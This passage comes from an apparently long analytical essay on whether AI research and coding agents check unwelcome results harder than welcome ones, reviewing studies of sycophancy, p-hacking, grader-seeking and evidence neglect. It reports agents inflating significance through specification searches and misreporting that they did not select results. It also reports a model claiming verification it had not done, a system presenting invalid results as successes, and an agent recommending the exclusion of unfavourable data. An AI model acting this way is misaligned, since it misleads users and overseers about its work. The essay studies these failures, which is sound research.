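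Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to missing decision rules. Claude Code often began by writing down what would count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates must be negative and significant. Under the blunt prompt, 12 of its 20 plans had no such rule, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended in support. Under the ordinary prompt, 9 plans had no rule. But missing rules seem to be only part of the explanation, because 18 runs under the blunt prompt ended in support, which must include at least 6 of the 8 that had a rule. None of the 11 runs with a rule under the ordinary prompt ended in support. Alizadeh and colleagues found only three runs that actively relaxed a rule, so stating one in advance seems to have protected against this less than they imply.

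This experiment is good evidence that a request can change an agent's verdict, but weaker evidence of sycophancy, because the agent was explicitly told to pick favourable results. It also doesn't show whether the agent checked its preferred estimates less carefully for errors.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) bears more directly on missed flaws. It asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce results from 54 papers, including some tasks where the agent had to notice that necessary data or code were missing. According to a blog post, *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a prompt that encouraged confirmation raised Codex's accuracy on reproducible tasks from 62.1 to 74.1 per cent but cut its detection of impossible ones from 90 to 60 per cent. If these second-hand figures are right, the prompt helped Codex reproduce findings when that was possible but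 made it miss the problem more often when it wasn't, as one would expect if the agent had stopped looking for reasons to doubt.

### Searching until the result is welcome

P-hacking is trying different specifications (choices of outcome, sample, control variables and statistical model) until one gives a statistically significant result. It is closer to unequal checking than a slanted verdict is, because the agent keeps working when an estimate is unwelcome and stops when it is welcome. But if the agent reports only the last estimate, the extra specifications do not count as checks under the coding rules set out earlier.

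Balani and Panda describe an experiment by Asher and colleagues (2026), *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, in which the two agents analysed four published political-science datasets with null or near-null results. The prompts combined two framings of the research with four levels of pressure for significance. When asked directly for significant results, the agents refused, calling this scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable. When the search for such results was presented as a way of reporting uncertainty, they systematically tried different specifications and produced inflated results. The inflation was greater where the research design left more room for choice. An analyst of a randomised trial can often just compare two groups, whereas an observational study requires many decisions about samples and controls.

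The refusals count against a crude version of the sycophancy view, in which agents give users whatever they ask for. A habit of seeking approval could still produce both refusal and compliance, since raters would presumably punish open misconduct and reward a treatment of uncertainty that sounds thorough. Because this broader view can explain either behaviour, testing it requires a prediction that could fail. One such prediction is that agents search harder when the first estimate is unwelcome than when it is welcome, with the wording of the request held fixed.

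Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) come close to testing this view in *Inference After Coding Agents*. They first gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A single test chosen in advance would give a significant result 5 per cent of the time. The agents reported one between 54 and 98 per cent of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54 per cent and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88. An analyst who ran 15 independent tests and reported only the most significant would also reach about 54 per cent.

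They then took advantage of the fact that an agent, unlike a human analyst, can start again with no memory of its earlier work. After the agent had chosen an analysis, they reran it many times on subsamples of the data. In some subsamples the chosen analysis looked at least as favourable as it had originally, and in others it looked worse. They compared how often the agent chose it again:

*λ* = probability of choosing the analysis when it looks favourable ÷ overall probability of choosing it

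If *λ* is 1, the agent's choice does not depend on the result. If it is 2, the agent is twice as likely to choose the analysis when the result is good. Multiplying the reported *p*-value by *λ* corrects for this selection. When there is no true effect, a valid test gives a *p*-value below 0.03 in 3 per cent of datasets. Among the datasets on which the agent chooses that test, the proportion is 3 per cent times *λ*. With a *λ* of 2, a reported *p*-value of 0.03 therefore becomes 0.06.

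Agents differed in how much the results influenced their choice of analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents data from a well-known 1994 study of minimum wages and asked for the most statistically compelling result. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when it looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 settled on the same specification every time. On data about immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Some agents claimed not to be selecting results when they were. Some also adjusted their figures for the number of tests they had run, but this did not solve the problem because the results had influenced which tests they included.

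An advantage of this design over the studies of reports is that it keeps the analysis the same and changes only whether the data favour it, much as the scrutiny gap requires. But *λ* describes which analysis the agent finally reports, not how the agent reached it. An agent that immediately dropped an unwelcome estimate could have the same *λ* as one that ran 40 specifications before picking the best, without either having checked its code.

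*Claude Code 50*, a Substack post, describes giving Claude Code prompts intended to prime its expectations about minimum wages. In the logs, the agent ran a model, looked at the estimate and said openly that it would try a different model because the effect was not what it expected. It did this even though it had been made to read a review article full of warnings about one of the standard methods. The logs show an unexpected result prompting further work, but testing for an asymmetry would also require a count of how often the agent moved on after an estimate it did expect. It is unclear whether the expectation came from the prompt or from what the model had already learned about minimum wages.

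*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes something similar in commercial work, where an agent helps staff run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of users. The staff want positive results, and in a number of sessions the agent recommended removing the readings from unfavourable days. One user asked it to look for "any valid reasons" to remove a date. An outage could be a valid reason, but an outage on a favourable day would distort the result just as badly, and nobody had asked the agent to look for one. The company now audits completed sessions for exclusions that someone added after seeing the results. The paper does not give the number of sessions affected, and the users in these cases often directed the search themselves.

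### Approval from a grader

In many of the cases in the previous section, no user hoped for a particular answer. The approval view can still apply if models have learned to write for a grader even when nobody mentions one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, offers a hint of this. Readouts of the model's internal activity included references to a grader that was not in the prompt.

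That makes the mechanism more plausible, since a model can hardly aim for a grader's approval without representing the grader in some way. But expecting a grader could just as well make an agent check more. The readouts would support the view only if they were linked to checking itself, for example by appearing more often when the agent accepts a welcome result than when it audits one. A planted-flaw test in the same system card more directly tests whether agents neglect evidence in general.

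*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes cases in which the likely audience was a reviewer. Its system was meant to take a machine-learning idea from conception to publication with as little human help as possible. Six agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro handled stages such as generating hypotheses, planning experiments and evaluating the output, while Claude Code did the programming and wrote the papers. In the case studies, the system presented invalid results as successes, even though a separate agent was assigned to evaluate them. The paper suggests that the models' training caused this, but that is a conjecture, and testing it would require versions of the same model trained on different rewards. The agents' own hypotheses could also have caused it, because their plans had predicted success.

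This view is hard to test because its predictions depend on what graders are assumed to like. In the simulated slip experiment in Fei and colleagues' collection, the agent defended a refutation that depended on how faint it had made the signal. The approval view predicts this behaviour if graders like tough-minded negative findings, but predicts the opposite if they like positive ones. An experiment would therefore have to fix the graders' preferences in advance, for instance by telling some agents that the grader rewards new effects and others that it rewards well-supported null results, and then count the checks that each group runs on the same result.

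## The view that surprising results deserve more checking

An agent could check unwelcome results harder because they are more likely to be wrong, which is a good reason, unlike confirmation bias or sycophancy. Suppose many earlier trials have found that text-message reminders reduce missed appointments. If the hospital's agent then finds 12 per cent more missed appointments among patients who got a reminder, a faulty join is a more likely explanation than a real effect, and the agent should check its code before reporting the result. It has less reason to check if it finds 12 per cent fewer, because that agrees with the earlier trials.

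An agent that checked results harder only because they were surprising would behave differently from a biased one. It would check unwelcome results much harder than welcome ones when earlier evidence strongly supported the hypothesis, but would check both equally when the hypothesis was as likely to be false as true, however much the user wanted it to be true. A user's expectation can itself be evidence, though. Hospital staff, for example, may know things about their patients that the agent doesn't.

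### Why a surprising result is more likely to be an error

The prior is the probability of the hypothesis before the result comes in. Suppose it is 0.8, and a bug reverses the result in 20 per cent of runs, whether the hypothesis is true or false. Runs without a bug always give the right answer. In 100 such investigations, the results would be as follows.

| | Hypothesis true (80) | Hypothesis false (20) | Share of results that are wrong |
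|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming result (68) | 64 correct | 4 wrong | 5.9% |
| Disconfirming result (32) | 16 wrong | 16 correct | 50% |

A check on a disconfirming result is therefore about 8.5 times as likely to find an error. There are four times as many true hypotheses as false ones, so bugs produce four times as many false noes as false yeses, and the false noes also make up part of a smaller group of results. If *p* is the prior and *e* is the share of runs with a bug, then

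share of confirming results that are wrong = (1 − *p*)*e* ÷ [*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*]

share of disconfirming results that are wrong = *pe* ÷ [*pe* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)]

At a prior of 0.5, the share of wrong results is *e*, here 20 per cent, for both confirming and disconfirming results, so this reason for checking them unequally disappears. At a prior of 0.95, 1.3 per cent of confirming results are wrong, compared with 83 per cent of disconfirming ones.

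Unequal checking can save a lot of effort when the prior is right. Suppose the agent in the table checks 10 per cent of its confirming results and 90 per cent of its disconfirming ones, and every check finds and corrects any error. It makes about 36 checks and leaves about 5 errors. The same number of checks spread evenly would leave about 13 errors, most of them against the hypothesis. The agent would report 82 results as support with unequal checking and 72 with even checking, when the correct number is 80.

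This argument assumes that bugs are as likely to hide a real effect as to create a false one, which isn't always true. In machine learning, for example, a new method usually looks better than it is if test data leak into its training data. If every bug produced a confirming result regardless of the truth, no disconfirming result would be wrong, and checking them would waste time even at a prior of 0.8. An agent that writes code with a hypothesis in mind may be especially prone to bugs that produce confirming results.

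### The cost of a misplaced prior

Suppose the agent still assumes a prior of 0.8, but only half the hypotheses it tests are true. Out of 100 results, 50 confirm and 50 disconfirm, and 10 of each are wrong. The agent checks 10 per cent of the confirming results, finds one error and changes that result to disconfirming. It checks 90 per cent of the disconfirming results, finds nine errors and changes those results to confirming. It therefore reports 50 − 1 + 9 = 58 results as support, although only 50 of the hypotheses are true.

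| | Checks 10% of confirming and 90% of disconfirming results | Checks half of each |
|---|---|---|
| Checks made | 50 | 50 |
| Remaining errors that favour the hypothesis | 9 | 5 |
| Remaining errors against it | 1 | 5 |
| Results reported as support | 58 | 50 |

Both policies leave ten errors, so overall accuracy would not distinguish them. But errors that mostly favour one side do more damage when someone combines the results, because they don't cancel out the way balanced errors tend to.

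The agent could have noticed that its prior was wrong if it had kept a record of each result before any correction. With a prior of 0.8, it should have expected 68 of its first 100 results to confirm, and only 50 did. An agent working on a single question has no such run of results, and its hypothesis may be something it wrote down ten minutes earlier. Writing down a hypothesis doesn't make it more likely to be true, so having one doesn't by itself justify unequal checking.

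### Kelly's defence of unequal scrutiny

Thomas Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, gives a defence that doesn't rely on a numerical prior. He starts with polarization, in which people who disagree read the same mixed evidence and end up further apart. He treats this as well confirmed, although *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* found that genuine shifts from a moderate to a more extreme view were infrequent. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that polarization is consistent with unbiased evaluation of evidence. But Kelly's main argument is about the extra scrutiny people give unwelcome evidence, and it holds even if polarization is rare.

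Kelly imagines Cebes, a character from Plato, hearing Socrates argue that humans have immortal souls. Cebes is confident that they don't. In one version, he reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a flaw, and stops there. In the other, the same suspicion makes him examine the argument unusually closely, and he discovers that a word changes its meaning halfway through. His earlier belief leads him to reject the argument in both versions, but in the second his reason is the flaw he found, which would be just as good a reason for someone who had hoped Socrates was right.

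Unlike the first Cebes, who explains the argument away, the second checks it. If an agent checks its code because of a disappointing result and finds a real bug, its reason for checking doesn't make the finding less sound.

Kelly also separates how hard to look from what to believe. The first is a practical question, and the answer can depend on whether someone has a flight to catch. Scientists spend more effort on anomalies than on observations that their theory already explains, and Kelly doesn't think this is unreasonable. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021), a reply to Kelly, says he is committed to the view that selective scrutiny is a rational practice. That overstates his position, since he is only hesitant to condemn in individuals what seems reasonable in science.

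Kelly is much less lenient about the beliefs that result. Suppose a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbour. A person who believes in deterrence will probably accept it as the explanation, while a person who doubts it will look for another. How strongly the figures support deterrence depends partly on which other explanations a person has thought of, so the support looks stronger to the believer. Over time, this gives existing beliefs an advantage, and Kelly concludes that anyone who knows about the process should be less confident in beliefs that have probably benefited from it. He compares it to hearing about a man called Leopold from a single informant, who passes on only unflattering stories. Thinking badly of Leopold is reasonable until one learns that the informant has been leaving out the flattering ones.

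Failing to make this adjustment is less excusable in an agent than in a person, because an agent's trace lists every check it ran, while people rarely remember which claims they accepted without much thought.

### How scientists judge unwelcome studies

Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, asked whether scientists rate a study more highly when they agree with its result. His first experiment used advanced graduate students in the sciences. According to MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, Koehler gave them weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and then showed them studies of low or high quality. The students preferred studies that agreed with these beliefs, and the effect was larger when the beliefs were strong.

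In the second experiment, Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. According to a blog post, *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), 38 per cent of the parapsychologists (about 74 people) and 30 per cent of the sceptics (about 39) replied. Each evaluated a made-up report of a telepathy experiment that was either well or badly designed and had either a positive or a negative result. Both groups gave higher ratings to reports that agreed with their views. The effect was somewhat larger among the sceptics, but with so few replies the difference could easily be due to chance.

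Koehler suggests that a Bayesian analysis may justify this pattern, but also gives arguments against judging science that way. The example with a prior of 0.8 supports the Bayesian defence. Half the disconfirming results come from runs with a bug, compared with 5.9 per cent of the confirming ones, so the result is evidence about the quality of the work behind it. A sceptic can therefore reasonably suspect that a report of successful telepathy conceals a fault, but this justifies suspicion only about what the report leaves out. If two reports describe the same method of randomisation, their results give no reason to call the method adequate in one and inadequate in the other.

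Koehler measured ratings rather than checking, but an earlier experiment came closer to measuring missed flaws. For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. The manuscripts accidentally included a typographical mistake that mattered technically, and MacCoun reports that reviewers were significantly more likely to notice it when the results were undesirable. Kelly's defence applies to the reviewers who caught the mistake, because the mistake was real. It doesn't help readers of the welcome version, who also needed to know about the mistake.

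Other work suggests that people's extra scrutiny comes partly from their preferences, not only from a sensible use of prior knowledge. In four studies with 4,010 participants, *Of preferences and priors* compared ratings of politically relevant research by people who knew the result with ratings by people who did not yet know it. People's preferences and prior beliefs independently influenced the ratings. A Bayesian could defend the influence of belief, at least in part, but not the influence of preference, because wanting a result doesn't make the opposite result more likely to be a mistake.

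Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, measured effort more directly. People spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs and searched harder for ways to refute them. The size and form of the effect depended on whether people held the belief with emotional conviction. This dependence looks like bias, since strong feelings do not change how often arguments are wrong. However, participants in the preliminary survey who felt strongly about an issue also said they knew more about it, so conviction may partly have reflected a better-informed prior.

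### Rejecting a result openly

Someone can also call a result incredible before finding a flaw in it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *I Defy the Data!*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalls being shown a study of prayer and in-vitro fertilisation in which treatment succeeded for 50 per cent of the women strangers had prayed for and 25 per cent of the others. He replied "I defy the data", meaning he was keeping his theory and thought the experiment was wrong. He didn't speculate about how the researchers had got their figures. He later heard that the study had been withdrawn and was probably fraudulent.

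Yudkowsky argues that scientists who feel unable to reject a result openly do it covertly, by hinting at incompetence or finding excuses. Rejecting the result openly would draw attention to it and make replication a priority. He adds that the replication should state a minimum effect size in advance and meet a stricter standard of significance than usual. Open rejection differs from explaining a result away because it admits that the theory and the result conflict. The hospital's agent could do the same by putting the 12 per cent increase at the top of its report, saying that it suspects an error it hasn't found, and proposing a check that would settle the matter.

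The opposite mistake is to accept a surprising claim by adjusting other beliefs to fit it. In *Your Strength as a Rationalist*, Yudkowsky describes hearing in a chatroom that paramedics had dismissed a man's chest pains and left. This contradicted what he knew about ambulances, but he told himself that medical staff who seem unworried are usually right. The story turned out to be false. The MiniMax M3 agent that presented a tenfold unit error as a critical finding made a similar mistake, and being more suspicious of surprising results would have helped it.

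Yudkowsky allows defying only one experiment, and the Bayesian example gives a similar limit. A prior of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the hypothesis. Each independent disconfirming result is four times as likely if the hypothesis is false, so it divides the odds by four. The first such result makes the odds even, and the second lowers the probability of the hypothesis to 20 per cent.

One commenter on the post quotes the physicist Murray Gell-Mann as an apparent counterexample. In 1957, he and a few colleagues published a theory that disagreed with seven experiments, and all seven turned out to be wrong. If each experiment had an independent 20 per cent chance of error, the theory would have needed prior odds of more than 16,000 to 1 to remain more likely true than false. Perhaps the experiments shared faults, or their error rates were higher. Physicists also tell this kind of story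 less often when the experiments turn out to be right.

### Using the same belief twice

Lord and colleagues found that students rated studies of the death penalty according to whether they agreed with them. In a passage that Kelly quotes, Lord and colleagues accept that people may reasonably give more credence to studies that fit a truth they know or strongly assume. Their objection, quoted by MacCoun, was that the students then used the evidence "to bolster the very theory or belief" that had justified treating it unevenly.

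Suppose an agent with a prior of 0.8 gets one confirming and one disconfirming result, each with the usual 20 per cent chance of being reversed by a bug. The results cancel out, so the probability should still be 0.8. But if the agent dismisses the disconfirming result because the hypothesis is probably true, and counts the confirming result in full, its probability rises to 0.94. After five results of each kind, the probability should still be 0.8, but the agent's is above 0.999.

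The agent has counted its prior twice by using it as a reason to ignore the disconfirming result. That result should lower the probability from 80 to 50 per cent, compared with a fall from 50 to 20 per cent if the agent had begun with no opinion. The higher final probability already accounts for the prior.

Kelly rejects even the uneven weighting that Lord and colleagues allow, because it makes a person's final view depend on the order of the evidence. An agent that starts undecided and sees the confirming result first will reach 80 per cent confidence and then dismiss the disconfirming one. If it sees the same results in the opposite order, it will end at 20 per cent.

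A real bug is new information, so finding one is not double-counting. But the agent must also lower its confidence in the hypothesis when it looks for a bug and finds none. In the example, the hypothesis has a 50 per cent chance of being true after one disconfirming result. If a check finds half of all bugs, a check that finds nothing should reduce that to 33 per cent. An agent that treats each failed search only as a reason to search again is protecting its hypothesis, even if every check is good.

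### When a gap is a bias

MacCoun concludes that biased interpretations are sometimes defensible, provided the conditions justifying them are explicit. This suggests that an agent's extra checking of unwelcome results counts as bias if it exceeds what the prior and the error rate justify, or if the agent does not disclose it.

To apply the first part, researners need a prior that the agent or the experimenters recorded before the result, with a reason for it, such as earlier trials or the success rate of similar hypotheses. They also need an error rate, perhaps from planted flaws, and a rough estimate of the effort a check takes. If catching an error is worth ten times the effort of a check, the agent should check every result that has more than a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. At a prior of 0.8 and an error rate of 20 per cent, the agent should check every disconfirming result and no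 confirming ones, so a gap of 100 percentage points is justified. At a prior of 0.5, it should check everything, and no gap is justified. A gap of 45 points could therefore be a serious bias or too small, depending on the question, so experiments should use invented questions on which the agent has no relevant knowledge, or else measure its prior.

Outside experiments, researchers can check a random sample of the confirming results that the agent accepted unchecked. In the example of the misplaced prior, 20 per cent of these would be wrong, the same share as among the disconfirming results the agent did check. That would show that the agent had no good reason to check disconfirming results more than confirming ones. If the prior of 0.8 had been right, only about 6 per cent of the sample would have been wrong.

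The second part concerns the report. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* describes a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time. In 10,000 flips, it will land tails about 100 times, and a reporter who mentions only those flips can make the coin seem heavily biased towards tails without lying. Readers can correct for this only if they know how the reporter chose which flips to mention.

Readers can make the same kind of correction for an agent's checks if the agent discloses them. Suppose the agent that reported 58 supporting results also states that it checked 5 of 50 confirming results and 45 of 50 disconfirming ones, and that one in five of the results it checked in each group was wrong. A reader can infer that about 9 of the 45 unchecked confirming results are wrong, along with about 1 of the 5 unchecked disconfirming ones. Subtracting the 9 and adding the 1 corrects the count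 of supporting results from 58 to about 50.

Few studies of agents so far have recorded a prior, so the first part of the test is hard to apply to them. The second part, which requires disclosure, is sometimes easier to apply. Claude failed it when it told Schwartz that it had verified things it hadn't checked, even if its expectations about the physics were reasonable.

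## The view that agents neglect evidence of every kind

When Claude told Schwartz that it had verified things it hadn't checked, it may have checked too little without preferring one result to another. On this view, the hospital's agent would accept a 12 per cent rise in missed appointments as readily as a 12 per cent fall, and would miss the faulty join either way. Confirmation bias and sycophancy both require an agent to treat results differently depending on what they show, whereas neglect requires only that the agent often obtains a result and carries on without using or questioning it.

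### How neglect can look like bias

An agent that neglects confirming and disconfirming results equally will still make errors that all favour its hypothesis. Ignoring a confirming result does no visible harm, because the agent would have kept the hypothesis anyway. But if it ignores a disconfirming result, it can be left with a wrong hypothesis, which a reader of the trace is likely to notice.

Suppose an agent carries out 100 investigations, and its hypothesis is right in half of them. Each investigation produces three results, all of them correct, and the agent drops its hypothesis if it uses even one disconfirming result. A neglectful agent uses 30 per cent of its results, whatever they show. It keeps a wrong hypothesis only if it ignores all three results, and the probability of that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. The table compares this agent with a biased one that uses every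 confirming result.

| | Neglectful agent | Biased agent |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming results used | 30% | 100% |
| Disconfirming results used | 30% | 30% |
| Right hypotheses kept, out of 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong hypotheses kept, out of 50 | 17 | 17 |

The two agents give equally good answers and ignore the same amount of counterevidence. They differ only in how often they use confirming results, which someone looking for mistakes has little reason to count.

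If neglect is the main fault, agents should check few results of either kind, and they should miss planted flaws about as often in unwelcome results as in welcome ones. They should also ignore useful information that has no bearing on their hypothesis. Equal neglect of all evidence can't explain why Liu and Gao's models disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances. But neglect could still be the larger problem. An agent that checks 10 per cent of unwelcome results and 5 per cent of welcome ones has a scrutiny gap of only 5 points, and it leaves at least 90 per cent of each kind unchecked.

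### Evidence that agents collected but did not use

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. In four domains, including molecular simulation and atomic force microscopy, the agent mostly had to carry out a known procedure. In three others it had to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the ions in a solution, the layout of a hidden resistor network or a molecule from its spectra. Planning how to synthesise a molecule fell in between. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two simple scaffolds. All three are now old, with the GPT-4o version dating from August 2024 and the Claude version from September 2025.

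Ríos-García and colleagues studied how the agents reasoned by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn 626 traces into graphs. The traces came from ReAct, a scaffold in which the model writes out its reasoning between tool calls. The points in each graph were hypotheses, tests, pieces of evidence, judgments and commitments to an answer. Arrows ran from a hypothesis to its test, from the test to the evidence it produced, and from the evidence to any hypothesis or judgment it informed or contradicted. Arrows also ran from a hypothesis to its revised version.

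Ríos-García and colleagues then searched the graphs for patterns. They counted a piece of evidence as unused if no arrow led from it, and a hypothesis as untested if no arrow led from it to a test. They found unused evidence in 68 per cent of traces and untested hypotheses in 53 per cent. In 71 per cent, the agent never revised a hypothesis. It revised one in response to refuting evidence in 26 per cent, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7 per cent.

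Unused evidence was most common in the procedural tasks, where it appeared in 82 per cent of traces, compared with 66 per cent in synthesis planning and 60 per cent in the hypothesis-driven tasks. This fits the neglect view, since an agent following a procedure often has no hypothesis to protect. However, procedures also produce many outputs, such as lists of files, that an agent can reasonably leave unused.

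The results for each model give the neglect view some further support.

| Share of traces with at least one case | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence collected but not used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Hypothesis never tested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Hypothesis revised after refuting evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |

Agents recognised a contradiction and left it unresolved much less often than they left evidence unused. We might expect many unresolved contradictions if agents mainly protected their hypotheses, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis in more traces than it left a contradiction unresolved. Agents seem to have mostly failed earlier, by not connecting the evidence to anything. But a contradiction that the agent never noticed would count as unused evidence in these graphs, so some of the unused evidence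 may have been unwelcome.

In one trace that illustrates non-uptake, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂ and requested a list of molecules with that formula. It got 20 candidates, including the right one. After a side calculation, it wrote that it was looking back at the list, then tested methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate. That molecule has only 16 carbon atoms, so it cannot have been a correct entry on the list. The agent mentioned the list but did not use it to narrow its guesses.

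### How much the 68 per cent figure shows

The figure is the share of traces with at least one piece of unused evidence, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. An agent that ignored one piece in ten at random would ignore at least one in about 69 per cent of traces that contained eleven pieces. A more thorough agent can therefore look more neglectful because it collects more evidence. This may partly explain why GPT-OSS-120B scored so much lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5, since Ríos-García and colleagues say that stronger models recorded more evidence per trace.

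The 26 per cent figure is also a share of all traces, including those in which the agent's first hypothesis was right, so it does not mean that agents ignored three-quarters of refutations.

The graphs probably overstate neglect. A missing arrow counts against the agent, whether the agent ignored the evidence or the annotating model overlooked the connection. The annotating model was told to leave out any arrow it was unsure of. It also read each trace in short, overlapping stretches, so it may not have noticed when the agent used evidence much later. Three experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed with 95.7 per cent of the model's annotations, which suggests that few of its arrows were wrong. But they seem to have judged only the points and arrows it had drawn, so their agreement doesn't show how many arrows were missing.

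The method also depends on what agents write down. In another trace, GPT-4o mistook a directory for a file while setting up a simulation. Ríos-García and colleagues present this as a belief the agent never revised, but a later version of its script pointed to a file inside the directory. The agent evidently corrected the mistake without stating a new hypothesis.

More importantly for the neglect view, the published rates do not separate confirming evidence from disconfirming evidence. The two are also hard to separate using the graphs, because an arrow marks evidence that contradicts a hypothesis, and unused evidence has no such arrow. Some unused evidence, like the list of molecules, neither confirms nor disconfirms the hypothesis the agent is considering.

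The traces and annotations are public, however, so researchers could partly separate the results that supported a hypothesis from those that contradicted it. People who don't know what the agent did next could judge every result from a test of a stated hypothesis. Researchers could then compare how often the agent used each kind. Similar rates would support neglect, while a much lower rate for contradicting results would support confirmation bias. This comparison would still only measure whether agents use evidence, which is different from whether they check it.

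### Solutions that agents saw and ignored

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use information that would plainly help them. They took three existing sets of tasks and put the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-bench Verified (reported software bugs), the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, where agents manage simulated email, calendars and other apps, the help page listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task".

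Engländer and colleagues recorded whether the solution appeared in the agent's context and whether the agent then opened or ran it. They tested GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.7 and versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that they had trained further. On Terminal-Bench, the solution appeared in 79 to 81 per cent of runs, but the agents opened or ran it in only 37 to 50 per cent. On SWE-bench Verified, they used it in 6 to 17 per cent. The gap was widest for GLM-4.7 on AppWorld, where the command appeared in every run and the agent called it in 0.3 per cent.

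GLM-4.7 also sorted the runs in which an agent saw the solution but didn't use it, including its own runs, into five categories. It based each choice on the agent's reasoning in the three turns after each sighting. No run fell into the category for agents that suspected a trap. The percentages for the other four categories are below.

| | Never mentioned it | Mentioned it but made no plan to use it | Preferred its own approach | Planned to use it but didn't |
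|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, Terminal-Bench | 50.0 | 44.6 | 4.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AppWorld | 78.3 | 21.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, SWE-bench Verified | 96.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.7, Terminal-Bench | 75.7 | 19.5 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| GLM-4.7, AppWorld | 99.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.7, SWE-bench Verified | 98.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

These agents mostly overlooked the solution and rarely gave a reason for rejecting it. Confirmation bias doesn't explain this well, because the solution didn't contradict anything the agent had claimed. Sycophancy doesn't either, because using the solution would have helped the agent finish the user's task.

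One objection is that the agents may have thought using the solution was cheating. Developers often discourage models from looking for answer keys, and a model might avoid one without saying why. Anthropic's readouts of a grader that Claude Opus 5 didn't mention suggest that written reasoning can leave out things that influence a model. So the lack of stated suspicion is only moderate evidence that the agents had none.

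When Engländer and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B to find the file and run it, it did so in 95 per cent of runs. This shows that the agent could use the solution, but the instruction also gave it permission, which would have removed any worry about cheating. In a better test, they sent the agent a message when it first came across the file, asking it to consider whether anything it had observed was relevant. This gave no explicit permission but raised the rate of use from 37 to 53 per cent. Changing the filename to README.md, which agents routinely open and which doesn't suggest an answer key, made almost no difference. Reluctance to cheat may have played some part, but inattention explains these results better.

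The experiment shows that agents can disregard useful information they happen to have, but that information was a solution file rather than an experimental result, and using the file is not the same as checking a result. Agents have more reason to read a result they have just produced themselves, and the experiment doesn't show how they respond to one.

### Overlooking and explaining away

An agent overlooks a result if it never responds to the result in its later reasoning or actions. An agent that explains a result away has noticed the problem. Neither overlooking a result nor explaining it away counts as checking it, and both can leave a wrong hypothesis in place.

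Explaining away an unwelcome result is better evidence of bias than overlooking it, because the agent has recognised that the result is a problem for its hypothesis. But it isn't conclusive, since a careless agent might accept weak reasons for dismissing any result. Overlooking could also reflect bias, if the agent overlooks unwelcome results more often than welcome ones. Researchers would still need to compare how often agents explain away or overlook each kind of result.

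In one of Ríos-García and colleagues' traces, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained away a result that contradicted its hypothesis. It had proposed that an unknown molecule was an isopropyl ester and simulated that molecule's spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum showed one from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but in its final answer it said that simulations are approximate and gave the isopropyl ester anyway. Simulations can be wrong about a signal's exact position, but the six hydrogens came from the structure of the isopropyl group, so a more accurate simulation would still have shown six.

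Agents can respond to the same evidence by overlooking it or by explaining it away. In *SWEeper-Bench*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 open-source web applications, each with a known bug that appeared only after a series of user actions. The agent received the code, a running copy of the application and a general request to find and fix problems in one part of it. One application was Focalboard, a tool for organising projects. When a user shared a board with a colleague, the board should have appeared in the colleague's sidebar, but it didn't.

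Yao and colleagues looked at four agents' traces for this task, and all four had reached the sidebar with the missing board. Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 recognised the bug and fixed it. GPT-6 Astra moved on to other bugs without comment, so it apparently overlooked this one. Claude Opus 5 noticed that the board was missing but decided this was deliberate, because the application's existing tests did not expect the sidebar to change.

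Claude Opus 5's response is closer to explaining away, although it had some evidence for its explanation, because the tests did check that the sidebar stayed the same. But developers can write tests that treat a fault as correct behaviour, and Opus 5 relied on the tests without establishing what Focalboard was supposed to do for the person receiving the board. Sycophancy is an unlikely cause, because the user had asked it to look for bugs and would have welcomed this one.

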